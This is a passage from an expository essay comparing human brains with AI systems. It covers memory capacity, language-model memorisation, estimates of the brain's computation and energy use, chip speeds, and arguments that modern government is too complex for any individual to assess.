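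That is three times Landauer's rate, so his total may well be too low. The new rate is still below 10 bits per second. Someone who learned at this rate for every waking hour of a 100-year life would accumulate about 1.6 gigabytes. But 18 bits is a minimum, because the participants may have remembered details they weren't asked about.

### Skills and things nobody noticed

Merkle points out that Landauer's estimate leaves out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle. Nobody has a good measure of the bits in a skill, but a deliberately generous figure can be calculated from Matt Angle's estimate that the body's movements carry 465 bits per second. A person who remembered every bit of every movement for 16 hours a day over 100 years would store about 120 gigabytes. That is far more than the intake estimate but still about 400 times less than the synapse count. The true amount must be much smaller,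 since a cyclist can remember how to correct a wobble without remembering every wobble she has corrected.

People may also learn from things they don't notice. Zheng and Meister reply that this is possible in principle, but that nobody has proposed a convincing way for large amounts of information to enter the brain like this. In their example, kittens raised among stripes needed to learn only about 2 bits. That example concerns general features of a scene, but the brain can apparently also record particular objects that a person was ignoring. In the experiments in *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, words covered pictures of objects to draw attention away from them, but people still remembered the objects in detail. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Real-World Objects Are Represented in Visual Long-Term Memory*, adds that these people had not intended to learn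 the objects. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* found that unfamiliar objects influenced people's answers about three weeks later, even when the objects were hard to recall consciously.

These results weaken the reply, but unnoticed learning probably has limits. The ignored pictures were at the centre of gaze, and earlier research suggests that pictures at the edge leave no such memory. People also remember pictures poorly when each appears for less than half a second. Someone who stored 18 bits from a new object twice a second, without ever sleeping, would collect 14 gigabytes in 100 years. Unnoticed learning could therefore raise the intake estimate several-fold, but it would have to work very differently from anything in these experiments to approach 50 terabytes.

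### Exact copies and trained models

A 20-terabyte drive can hold 5,000 copies of everything that Zheng and Meister's hypothetical sleepless learner could absorb, and it returns each file unchanged. Both machines and libraries surpassed human memory in exact storage long ago.

A language model retains its training text through its parameters, which training adjusts so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that came next in the text. No parameter contains a particular sentence, and the model may reproduce one passage word for word and only the gist of another. It is hard to tell how much the model has memorised, because one that completes "17 × 6 =" correctly may be recalling the answer or calculating it.

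John Morris and colleagues (2025) got round this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings. Nothing in a random string helps to predict another, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising. The researchers measured how much the model reduces the number of bits needed to write down each string. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits without a model. If the trained model predicts every token with certainty, it has memorised all 704 bits. As more strings were added, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that limit, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 such strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only slightly.

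Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much factual knowledge language models store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers. They drew every detail at random from a known list, so they knew how many bits each one carried. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A person can learn a friend's birthday from far fewer repetitions.

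A model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. It would hold 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 125 gigabytes at 1 bit. These totals are extrapolations, since Morris's figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Text, and what a child sees

A person who hears four hours of speech a day at 160 words a minute and reads for an hour at 238 words a minute would take in about 53,000 words a day. Over 80 years, that is about 1.5 billion words, or 1.9 billion tokens. By 2024, developers commonly trained large models on 10 trillion tokens or more, over 5,000 times as much. At 4 bits per token, 10 trillion tokens carry 5 terabytes of information, more than ten times what a model with a trillion parameters can memorise. Such a model therefore has to discard most of the detail and keep patterns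 that apply to many texts.

| What is counted | Person | Model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| States of the physical store | 50 terabytes, from synapses | 2 terabytes, at 16 bits per parameter |
| Information available to learn from | under 5 gigabytes, including the genome | 5 terabytes of text |
| Information retained | about 0.125 gigabytes, from Landauer | 250–450 gigabytes |

The person has 25 times the model's capacity in the first row, but the model retains at least 2,000 times as much as the person in the last. Comparing the brain's synapses with the model's memorised facts, or the model's file size with what people remember, would confuse capacity with retention. Even the last row is uneven, because Landauer estimated how much people had learned in ordinary life, while the model's figure is the most it can hold after many repetitions.

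Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a social media post in 2024 that young children in fact receive far more data than language models. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and he allowed 10 bytes per second for each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so

2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10⁷ s ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

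LeCun counted a model's training text as 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his estimate, the child had received 50 times as much data. He concluded that machines can't reach human-level intelligence from text alone and need to learn from sensory data such as video.

In later talks he assumed only 1 byte per second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The recordings from guinea-pig retinas support the lower figure, since they imply about 1.25 bytes per second per fibre.

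LeCun's total for the child is a raw data rate multiplied by time. Much of what the optic nerve sends in one second is the same as what it sent in the second before, particularly when a child is looking at a bedroom ceiling. At the task-relevant rate of 10 bits per second, the same 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. The text then contains about 70,000 times as much as the child has taken in:

| How the bits are counted | Child of four | Training text | Larger side |
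|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's data rates (2024) | 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | Child, 50 times |
| 10 bits per second for the child, 4 bits per token for the text | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes | 5 × 10¹² bytes | Text, 70,000 times |

The second row's comparison is also unfair, because it counts only the information the child could act on but every unpredictable character of the text, including serial numbers and spelling mistakes that teach a model nothing useful. A fair comparison would count the information that improves performance on some defined task for both the child and the model, but nobody has measured that for a whole childhood.

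LeCun is right that comparing words alone leaves out most of a child's experience. A toddler who drops a cup learns something about gravity without hearing a word. But children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, though they receive none of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, so the volume of that data cannot explain the difference, at least for those abilities.

### Retrieval, forgetting and relevance

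People can retain information that they cannot recall. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the psychologist Richard Atkinson, who had learned sequences of words while working on his dissertation and learned the same words again sixty-seven years later. He did not recognise them, but he learned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one, which revealed a memory that asking him to recite the list would have missed.

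Language models also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. The same fact answers both questions, but the training text presumably mentions it much more often in one direction. GPT-4 is an old model, and the reverse question is easy for a model of any age if an article stating the fact is in its context window.

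Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than its memories strictly need. If he was right, some of the difference between 50 terabytes and 125 megabytes is capacity that helps with retrieval, much as a book's index takes up pages to help readers find facts without adding any.

Capacity also measures only how much a store can hold at one time. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. How fast people forget is separate from how fast they learn. Thompson (2005) reports in *Memory* that slow learners remember less than fast learners after a few weeks, but have forgotten about the same amount. A drive keeps its files until someone deletes them or the drive breaks. A language model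 keeps its parameters just as reliably, but training it on new material can damage what it learned before.

Forgetting is sometimes useful, as when a driver remembers where she parked today but not where she parked on earlier days. The size of a memory also does not indicate its importance. A chest scan may take up 100 million bits in a patient's file and a note of her penicillin allergy only a few hundred, but a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic needs the note.

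## Computation and speed in brains and processors

Nobody can count a brain's operations the way an engineer counts a chip's. Lawrence's embodiment factor relied on an uncertain figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for the brain. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second. Nerve cells don't do decimal arithmetic, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work.

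Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to predict when AI might match people. A philosopher by training, he reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts. He tried to estimate how many operations would be enough for any mental task people can do, which may be far more than the minimum. Similarly, if a bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one there, but a cleverer design might need half as many.

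### Synapses, spikes and operations

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, adds up the operations needed to imitate the signals between nerve cells. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate this with a single addition, or with more operations if it includes more detail. With 10 operations per spike, a typical calculation is

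10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike/s × 10 operations/spike = 10¹⁵ operations/s

All three inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith allows for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10¹³ operations per second and multiplying the highest gives 10¹⁷, which is his range for the whole brain.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second, which they can do in bursts but not on average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may overrepresent active cells, because an electrode easily misses a cell that rarely fires.

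The 100 operations allowed per spike cover the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, which takes 40 operations by one published estimate, and some of the changes involved in learning. The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Common models of a neuron take between 100 and a million operations per second, so modelling 100 billion neurons again takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The brain also has about as many glial cells as neurons, and some of them process information too. One study estimates that each glial cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, and Carlsmith doubts that including them would change the total much.

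His range could still be too low, because it counts operations only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, even at one operation per update. One artificial neural network that accurately predicts the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron uses about 10¹⁰ operations per second, so simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take about 10²¹ operations per second.

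The range could also be much too high, because the method may count details that don't matter to the result. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an NVIDIA chip that was widely used for AI when he wrote. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

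### Estimates from the retina, energy and bandwidth

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina. As Carlsmith describes the estimate, Moravec knew from robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image takes about 100 calculations. With a million optic-nerve fibres and ten images a second, the retina's work comes to

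10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations/s

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate falls inside Carlsmith's range, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per gram as the retina. It counts only the detection of edges and movement, although the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need far more computation. Scaled up to the whole retina, they would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith suggests that these figures may be higher than Moravec's partly because the newer models try to reproduce the cells' spikes instead of what the spikes achieve, and that the models may use more computation than the retina's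 function requires.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from image recognition. A program uses a billion operations to name the object in a photograph about as accurately as a person does, or 10¹⁰ operations per second at ten images a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the brain does the same job and how much more computation fully human performance would take. His guesses gave totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that he made up many of the inputs.

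The limit method uses a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. (The psychologist who estimated human memory was Thomas Landauer.) Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 J/s ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ J/bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits/s

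If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one computer operation can replace each step, 7 × 10²¹ operations per second are enough to match the brain. Neither assumption is certain. The first could fail because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to recover its inputs. But the brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum, since a typical spike in the cortex releases tens of billions of times the energy needed to erase one bit.

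The communication method is to estimate the brain's computation from the capacity of its internal connections. One rough estimate puts that capacity at 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over longer distances. The V100 has ten times the first capacity and 300 times the second. If evolution balanced communication and arithmetic as chip designers do, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ operations per second. The research group AI Impacts used a similar comparison with supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith did not check these estimates closely and gives them little weight.

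Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives much higher figures because an emulation has to copy how a brain works, whereas Carlsmith's computer only has to produce the same results. The roadmap's estimates range from 10¹⁵ for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of the random behaviour of individual molecules. Participants at a workshop on the subject mostly expected the necessary detail to lie between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model of the cells' chemistry, at 10²⁵.

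| Starting point | Assumption that matters most | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and spikes | 1 to 100 operations per spike | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, Moravec | Detecting edges and movement is enough | 10¹⁴ |
| Retina, newer models | The computer must reproduce the cells' firing | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Image recognition | Share of the brain that does this job | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy | Each useful step erases at least one bit | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
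| Internal connections | Brains balance arithmetic and communication as computers do | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2008 roadmap | The computer must copy cells or their chemistry | 10¹⁸–10²⁵ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent. These are one person's careful judgments, and the field has no consensus. Agreement among the mechanistic estimates he cites isn't independent confirmation, because nearly all of them are calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of spikes.

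### A chip with enough operations for 17 brains

NVIDIA's Rubin chip has a listed speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are precise enough to represent the effect of a spike. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, one chip is fast enough to match about 17 brains. It could match 1,750 brains at the low end of his range and about a sixth of one at the high end. The data centre of 40,000 chips described earlier would reach 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to match 700,000 brains at the middle figure.

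But a chip also has to get the numbers to its arithmetic units. Suppose it imitates a brain in which spikes reach synapses 10¹⁴ times a second, and each time it fetches one byte from memory to look up the strength of the synapse. It would have to fetch 100 terabytes per second, five times what Rubin's memory connection can carry. If it needed 10 operations each time a spike reached a synapse, the chip could do arithmetic 17 times as fast as it needed to, but its memory connection would still be too slow. More efficient programs might avoid some of this traffic, but we can't tell whether they would from the number of operations.

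The larger obstacle is not knowing which operations to perform. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million operations per second for each neuron, working out when they all fire would take about 300 million operations per second, a trivial amount for a modern computer. Yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers did not know enough about how the neurons work.

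A lack of computing power also doesn't explain why machines in 2020 couldn't do everything a person can. The V100 cost about $10,000, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, exceeded the top of Carlsmith's range. A computer needs both enough computing power and the right software to do a task, and the estimates don't measure how hard that software is to create.

A count of operations can also make the brain look inefficient at tasks it did not evolve to do. A computer multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, while a person needs many minutes and billions of neurons, but long multiplication is a poor test of what the brain's hardware could do.

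### Thirty years of operations

AI developers mostly create the software by training, which takes far more computation than using the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to learn how, a billion times as many. A person's learning can be put on the same scale. Thirty years are about 950 million seconds, so

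10¹⁵ operations/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, reports that its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, a third of this lifetime figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty lifetimes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to read the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. At its listed speed, the 40,000-chip data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in 24 minutes, though real training runs achieve only part of that speed.

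The lifetime figure is as uncertain as the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ operations per lifetime, so GPT-4's training equals between a fifth of a lifetime and 2,000 lifetimes of brain computation.

The two totals also count different things. The person's includes everything the brain did in thirty years, such as walking, digesting and sleeping, whereas the model's covers only its training. The person starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and people disagree about whether to count that as part of the training. The genome can hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes, which limits how much evolution could pass on, but finding that information may have taken an enormous amount of trial and error.

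The comparison shows that developers can afford training runs on the scale of a human lifetime's computation, but what a model learns also depends on the data and the training method. If only the number of operations mattered, a model trained with twenty lifetimes' worth should have all the knowledge and skills of a thirty-year-old. GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person but could not always retrieve them, as its trouble with celebrities' parents showed.

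### Slow cells and fast wires

A brain and a chip may perform similar numbers of operations per second, but their individual parts work at very different speeds. In one laboratory study, human neurons reached 338 spikes a second and briefly 453. A processor with a one-gigahertz clock can begin a new step a billion times a second, more than two million times the neurons' highest rate.

Signals also travel more slowly in the body than in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres per second, and many others are much slower. According to Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), electric cables carry signals at 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light and optical fibres at about 70 per cent. A signal from a tall person's foot takes at least 14 milliseconds to reach the brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres.

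Size partly cancels this advantage. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and less in fibre, so a signal takes about 480 ticks of a one-gigahertz clock to cross a 100-metre data centre by fibre. A signal at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds, less than the gap between two spikes of a neuron firing at its fastest. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre is much more spread out than the brain. Its chips have to do a lot of work on their own between messages, or they will be idle most of the time.

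The brain makes up for slow neurons by using many at once. People can recognise about ten images a second. In a tenth of a second, even a neuron firing 400 times a second produces only 40 spikes, so recognition can't involve more than a few dozen steps in sequence. But millions of cells can work on each step.

Addition shows how much working in parallel can help. One processor that adds a billion numbers per second needs ten seconds to add ten billion. Billions of slow adders, each taking a hundredth of a second per addition, could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves how many numbers are left, so 34 rounds are enough, and the answer arrives in about a third of a second if passing the results along takes no time.

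AI chips use the same approach. With a clock of one or two gigahertz, Rubin must perform about ten million operations per tick to reach its listed speed. But some work can't be divided this way. Sandberg's example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where each position depends on the one before. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, adding processors can't make the whole task more than ten times faster.

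A language model's writing is largely sequential too, since it produces one token at a time. For the model with 100 gigabytes of parameters, the limit on a single Rubin chip was 192 tokens per second, or about 5 milliseconds per token. A one-gigahertz clock ticks 5 million times in that time, but the chip spends most of it fetching parameters from memory, so a faster clock would hardly help. The chip produces tokens at roughly the rate a busy neuron fires, although each token takes 200 billion operations.

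A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second takes about ten seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. A person can tell whether a picture shows a cat in well under a second. But the model is still much faster on a question that would take a person an hour of reading.

### How much faster computing could get

Physics sets a maximum speed for any computer. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated this limit for a one-litre computer in 2000. As Sandberg notes, the computer's contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the figure is a poor guide to the speed of machines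 that anyone could build.

The strength of chemical bonds limits how fast ordinary matter can change state. Above about 10¹⁵ changes per second, each change takes more energy than the bonds can withstand, and the material starts to break up. Sandberg estimates that the computers of 2018 were about 100,000 times slower than this. Single electronic and optical switches can already operate in about a picosecond, a thousandth of a one-gigahertz clock cycle.

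Better algorithms can also save time without faster hardware. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, reduced the work for N measurements from about N² steps to about N log N. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Sandberg cites an estimate that better algorithms have often contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Nobody can predict improvements in algorithms the way they can predict improvements in hardware, because predicting a new idea is often as hard as having it.

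His most optimistic figure is for operations per second per dollar. He fitted past data with curves that eventually level off, and the median curve rises by another 20 orders of magnitude. That seems far too high for computers of the present kind. Rubin, including its share of the data centre's other equipment, uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation. Erasing eight bits at body temperature takes at least 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 6 million times less. Unless electricity became almost free, the cost of power would stop the improvement long before it reached 20 orders of magnitude. Computers that avoid erasing bits could go further, but Carlsmith reports that they would need extraordinarily precise engineering.

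Communication is different because it already runs close to the speed of light. Replacing optical fibre with a link at full light speed would shorten the delay between two cities by only 30 per cent. The volume of data can still grow a great deal, and Sandberg mentions a trend of 50 per cent a year for internet users. But a message from London to Sydney, 17,000 kilometres away, will always take at least 57 milliseconds. Time compression, Sandberg's term for the shrinking time that computed and automated processes take, can therefore go much further inside a computer than between distant computers.

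Sensor speed is also limited. A camera taking a million pictures a second collects only a thousandth as much light per picture as one taking a thousand, so its pictures are dimmer and noisier. Motors, valves and other moving parts respond more slowly than processors, and larger ones are usually slower still. A computer that finishes its calculation in a microsecond may have to wait a full second for a valve to close.

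### Twenty watts

The brain uses about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. The V100 uses 300 watts. The 40,000-chip data centre has 100 megawatts, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and networking. Each chip's share is enough to power 125 brains.

Whether the brain or the chip does more computation per joule depends on how many operations per second the brain is estimated to perform. At 10¹⁵, the brain performs 50 trillion operations per joule against the chip's 7 trillion, making it about seven times more efficient. At 10¹⁷ it is about 700 times more efficient, but at 10¹³ the chip is 14 times more efficient. Von Neumann put the brain's advantage at a factor of 10,000 in the era of vacuum tubes and early transistors.

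Comparing the energy per bit of text avoids this uncertainty. A typist's brain uses 20 joules a second to produce 10 bits, or 2 joules per bit. A Rubin chip running 100 conversations at once uses 2,500 joules a second to produce 40,000 bits, or 0.06 joules per bit. The chip needs about a thirtieth of the energy per bit, even without counting the rest of the typist's body. But the typist's brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping her upright, and the comparison doesn't measure the value of either text.

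For most purposes, the price of the energy matters more than the amount. The chip and its share of the cooling use 2,500 watts, which costs 25 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than a typist's wage. A small battery-powered drone cannot carry a power supply that large, so the brain's 20 watts would be an advantage there.

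## The argument that society is too complex for any individual to assess

A slow decision-maker can still decide well if the problem is small enough, so a comparison of speeds does not by itself show that machines will outpace people. Many writers add an argument about the size of the problem:

1. A good decision requires someone to assess the interactions that affect its result.
2. In modern societies these interactions grow faster than people's capacity to assess them.
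3. So individuals, including leaders, increasingly decide without understanding.

Suppose a minister is considering a higher fuel tax. The tax may affect commuting, food prices, haulage jobs and rents in distant suburbs. These also affect one another, since people who move closer to work to save fuel push up rents in the city.

Arithmetic makes the second premise plausible. A set of n things contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 things make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Interactions among three or more things add many more combinations. Even five interacting variables were too many for Halford's participants.

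But the formula counts every possible interaction, and most of them don't matter. For example, it counts the price of petrol in Ohio and the number of violin teachers in Lisbon as a pair. The minister can ignore nearly all the pairs in a society, so whether society is too complex for one person to assess depends on how many remain.

### Four versions, from 1957 to 2023

In *Models of Man* (1957), the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that the mind can solve only very small problems compared with those that fully rational behaviour would require. He called this bounded rationality. People cope by what he called satisficing, which means searching only until they find an option that is good enough.

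Someone looking for a flat might accept the first one that costs under $1,500 a month and is within 40 minutes of her work. If one flat in 20 qualifies, she will view about 20 on average, whether the city has 2,000 flats or 2 million. She may miss a better one, but her search takes no more work in a larger city.

Simon also argued, in a 1971 essay on organisations, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". An information system therefore helps a manager only if it takes in more than it gives out. A computer that sends her 50 extra reports makes her job harder. It would help her if it went through the 50 and passed on only the two that need a decision.

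Douglas Engelbart, an engineer later known for the computer mouse, was more concerned with the growth of the problems. He wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that population and output were rising, that the complexity of people's problems was rising even faster, and that solutions were becoming more urgent as activity sped up and spread across the globe.

Yet he thought a lack of intelligence was probably not what held people back. Tools, language, methods and training already let them break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind, and he wanted computers to extend this. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while the computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still decides where the window goes, without having to calculate the angles.

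Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, recast the argument as one about supply and demand. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995), an article on whether poor countries can adapt to scarce resources, defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems. It can be technical, such as a drought-tolerant crop, or social, such as an arrangement to send food to regions that run short. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the least it needs to stay as satisfied as it is now, despite the scarcity. Its supply is what it actually delivers, and a gap opens when this falls short of the requirement. Scarcity tends to raise the requirement by making problems more complex and urgent. It can also raise the supply, because higher prices reward inventors, but market failures, social friction, a shortage of capital and the limits of science may hold the supply back.

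In a book with the same title, Homer-Dixon (2000) extended the idea to a world he described as rapidly becoming more complex, unpredictable and fast-paced. He said in Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A* that political leaders were probably as able as their predecessors but looked inadequate because their problems had become so much harder. He added that very few people could keep up with all the information that reached a leader's desk.

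In the same interview he also blamed interest groups, which could now swamp politicians with faxes and emails and block any bold policy. A leader whom lobbyists block may understand the problem well, so a poor decision does not by itself show that the problem was too complex.

Homer-Dixon admitted in 1995 that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, so nobody can check whether the requirement for it is outgrowing the supply. He also drew on the economist Paul Romer's point that many people can use one idea at the same time. A city that works out how to halve its water leaks can share the method with a thousand others without anyone there having to become cleverer. In *Why I believe issues such as BSE and Aids demand new ways* (Times Higher Education, 2000), he accepted that the supply was increasing but said that ingenuity had to be in the right place at the right time.

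Atreides (2023) makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *The Human Governance Problem*. He argues that government has become too complex for people's "cognitive bandwidth", roughly the amount they can consider before they have to simplify. He gives no figure for it, but suggests that a ten-page research paper is enough to make many people simplify. The United States tariff schedule had 4,334 pages in 2022, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. When people exceed their bandwidth, they rely on mental shortcuts that lead to systematic errors. Atreides thinks rules meant to correct those errors can easily make matters worse, because they make government more complex.

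His remedy is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as an average person and has consciousness, emotions and free will. Such a system could enlarge its own mind to suit a problem. It would advise governments but not make the decisions. It would also find loopholes in their laws and propose simpler laws. He would introduce it in stages, with many systems based on different philosophies and cultures checking one another. He expects humanity to die out without such systems.

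The case for this remedy is weak. Atreides reports no test in which such a system gave a government better advice, and his own laboratory was preparing to offer such a system. His examples also have simpler explanations. Since 1922, states in the American South-West have allocated 15 million acre-feet a year from the Colorado River, which on average carries significantly less. Anyone can see the problem by comparing the two numbers, but it is hard to solve because some of the states must accept less water.

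Atreides also writes that groups of people can already reach a kind of superintelligence by working together in ways that reduce bias. If so, a government is not limited to what one person can assess.

### A thermostat and its disturbances

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a regulator needs in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator is anything that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Suppose that if the regulator always responded in the same way, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then

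O ≥ D / R  or, in bits,  log₂ O ≥ log₂ D − log₂ R

D is the number of different disturbances, R is the number of different responses and O is the number of different outcomes that still occur. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Holding the outcome constant (O = 1) requires at least as many responses as disturbances.

Suppose the temperature outside a house takes one of eight values, from 0 to 14 degrees in steps of two. A heater with two settings warms the house to either 10 or 18 degrees above the outside. Using the high setting for the four lowest outside temperatures and the low setting for the others gives indoor temperatures of 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees. Two settings cannot reduce the number of indoor temperatures below four, because 8 / 2 = 4. A heater with eight settings could keep the house at exactly 20 degrees.

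(An ordinary thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, but it can do so many times. If it chooses once a minute, the heater can run for anything from 0 to 60 minutes in an hour, which gives 61 different amounts of heat.)

In Ashby's law, D includes only disturbances that affect the outcome the regulator is trying to control, and those with the same effect count as one. A government may therefore need far fewer responses than the millions of different things that can go wrong in a country. Wind, cloud and an open window all cool a room, and a thermostat responds to them in the same way because it measures only the room's temperature. Traffic outside doesn't count because it doesn't affect the temperature. If the residents are comfortable anywhere between 18 and 24 degrees, the heater with two settings is good enough. Insulation would further reduce the number of settings needed.

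The variety a government needs therefore depends on what it is trying to achieve. A central bank that wants inflation near 2 per cent can raise or lower interest rates without a separate response for each of the millions of prices in the economy. A welfare office that wants every child in a city to have enough to eat faces many more relevant disturbances, such as a lost job, an illness or a broken cooker. It can employ hundreds of caseworkers to respond to them. R is then the number of responses available to the whole office, and no single caseworker has to know them all.

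Measuring the outcome instead of its causes delays the response. A thermostat, for example, reacts only after the room has started to cool. This delay is harmless in a house but may be disastrous in a nuclear reactor or a bank run, where the first large error can be impossible to undo.

### How long it would take to read the rules

Written law offers a way to put numbers to the second premise. The Code of Federal Regulations contains the general and permanent rules of United States federal agencies. McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, reports that federal regulations shrank by 611,419 words under the second Trump administration, or 0.57 per cent. That implies a total of about 107 million words. At 240 words a minute,

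107,000,000 words ÷ 240 words/minute ≈ 446,000 minutes ≈ 7,400 hours

Someone reading full-time, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish the regulations in 3.7 years. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) puts the federal statutes at 21.4 million words in 2019, which would add about nine months. State law, local law and court decisions would add more. At the theoretical maximum worked out earlier, a single Rubin chip could read the regulations in about 25 minutes, although they would fill more than 130 context windows of a million tokens.

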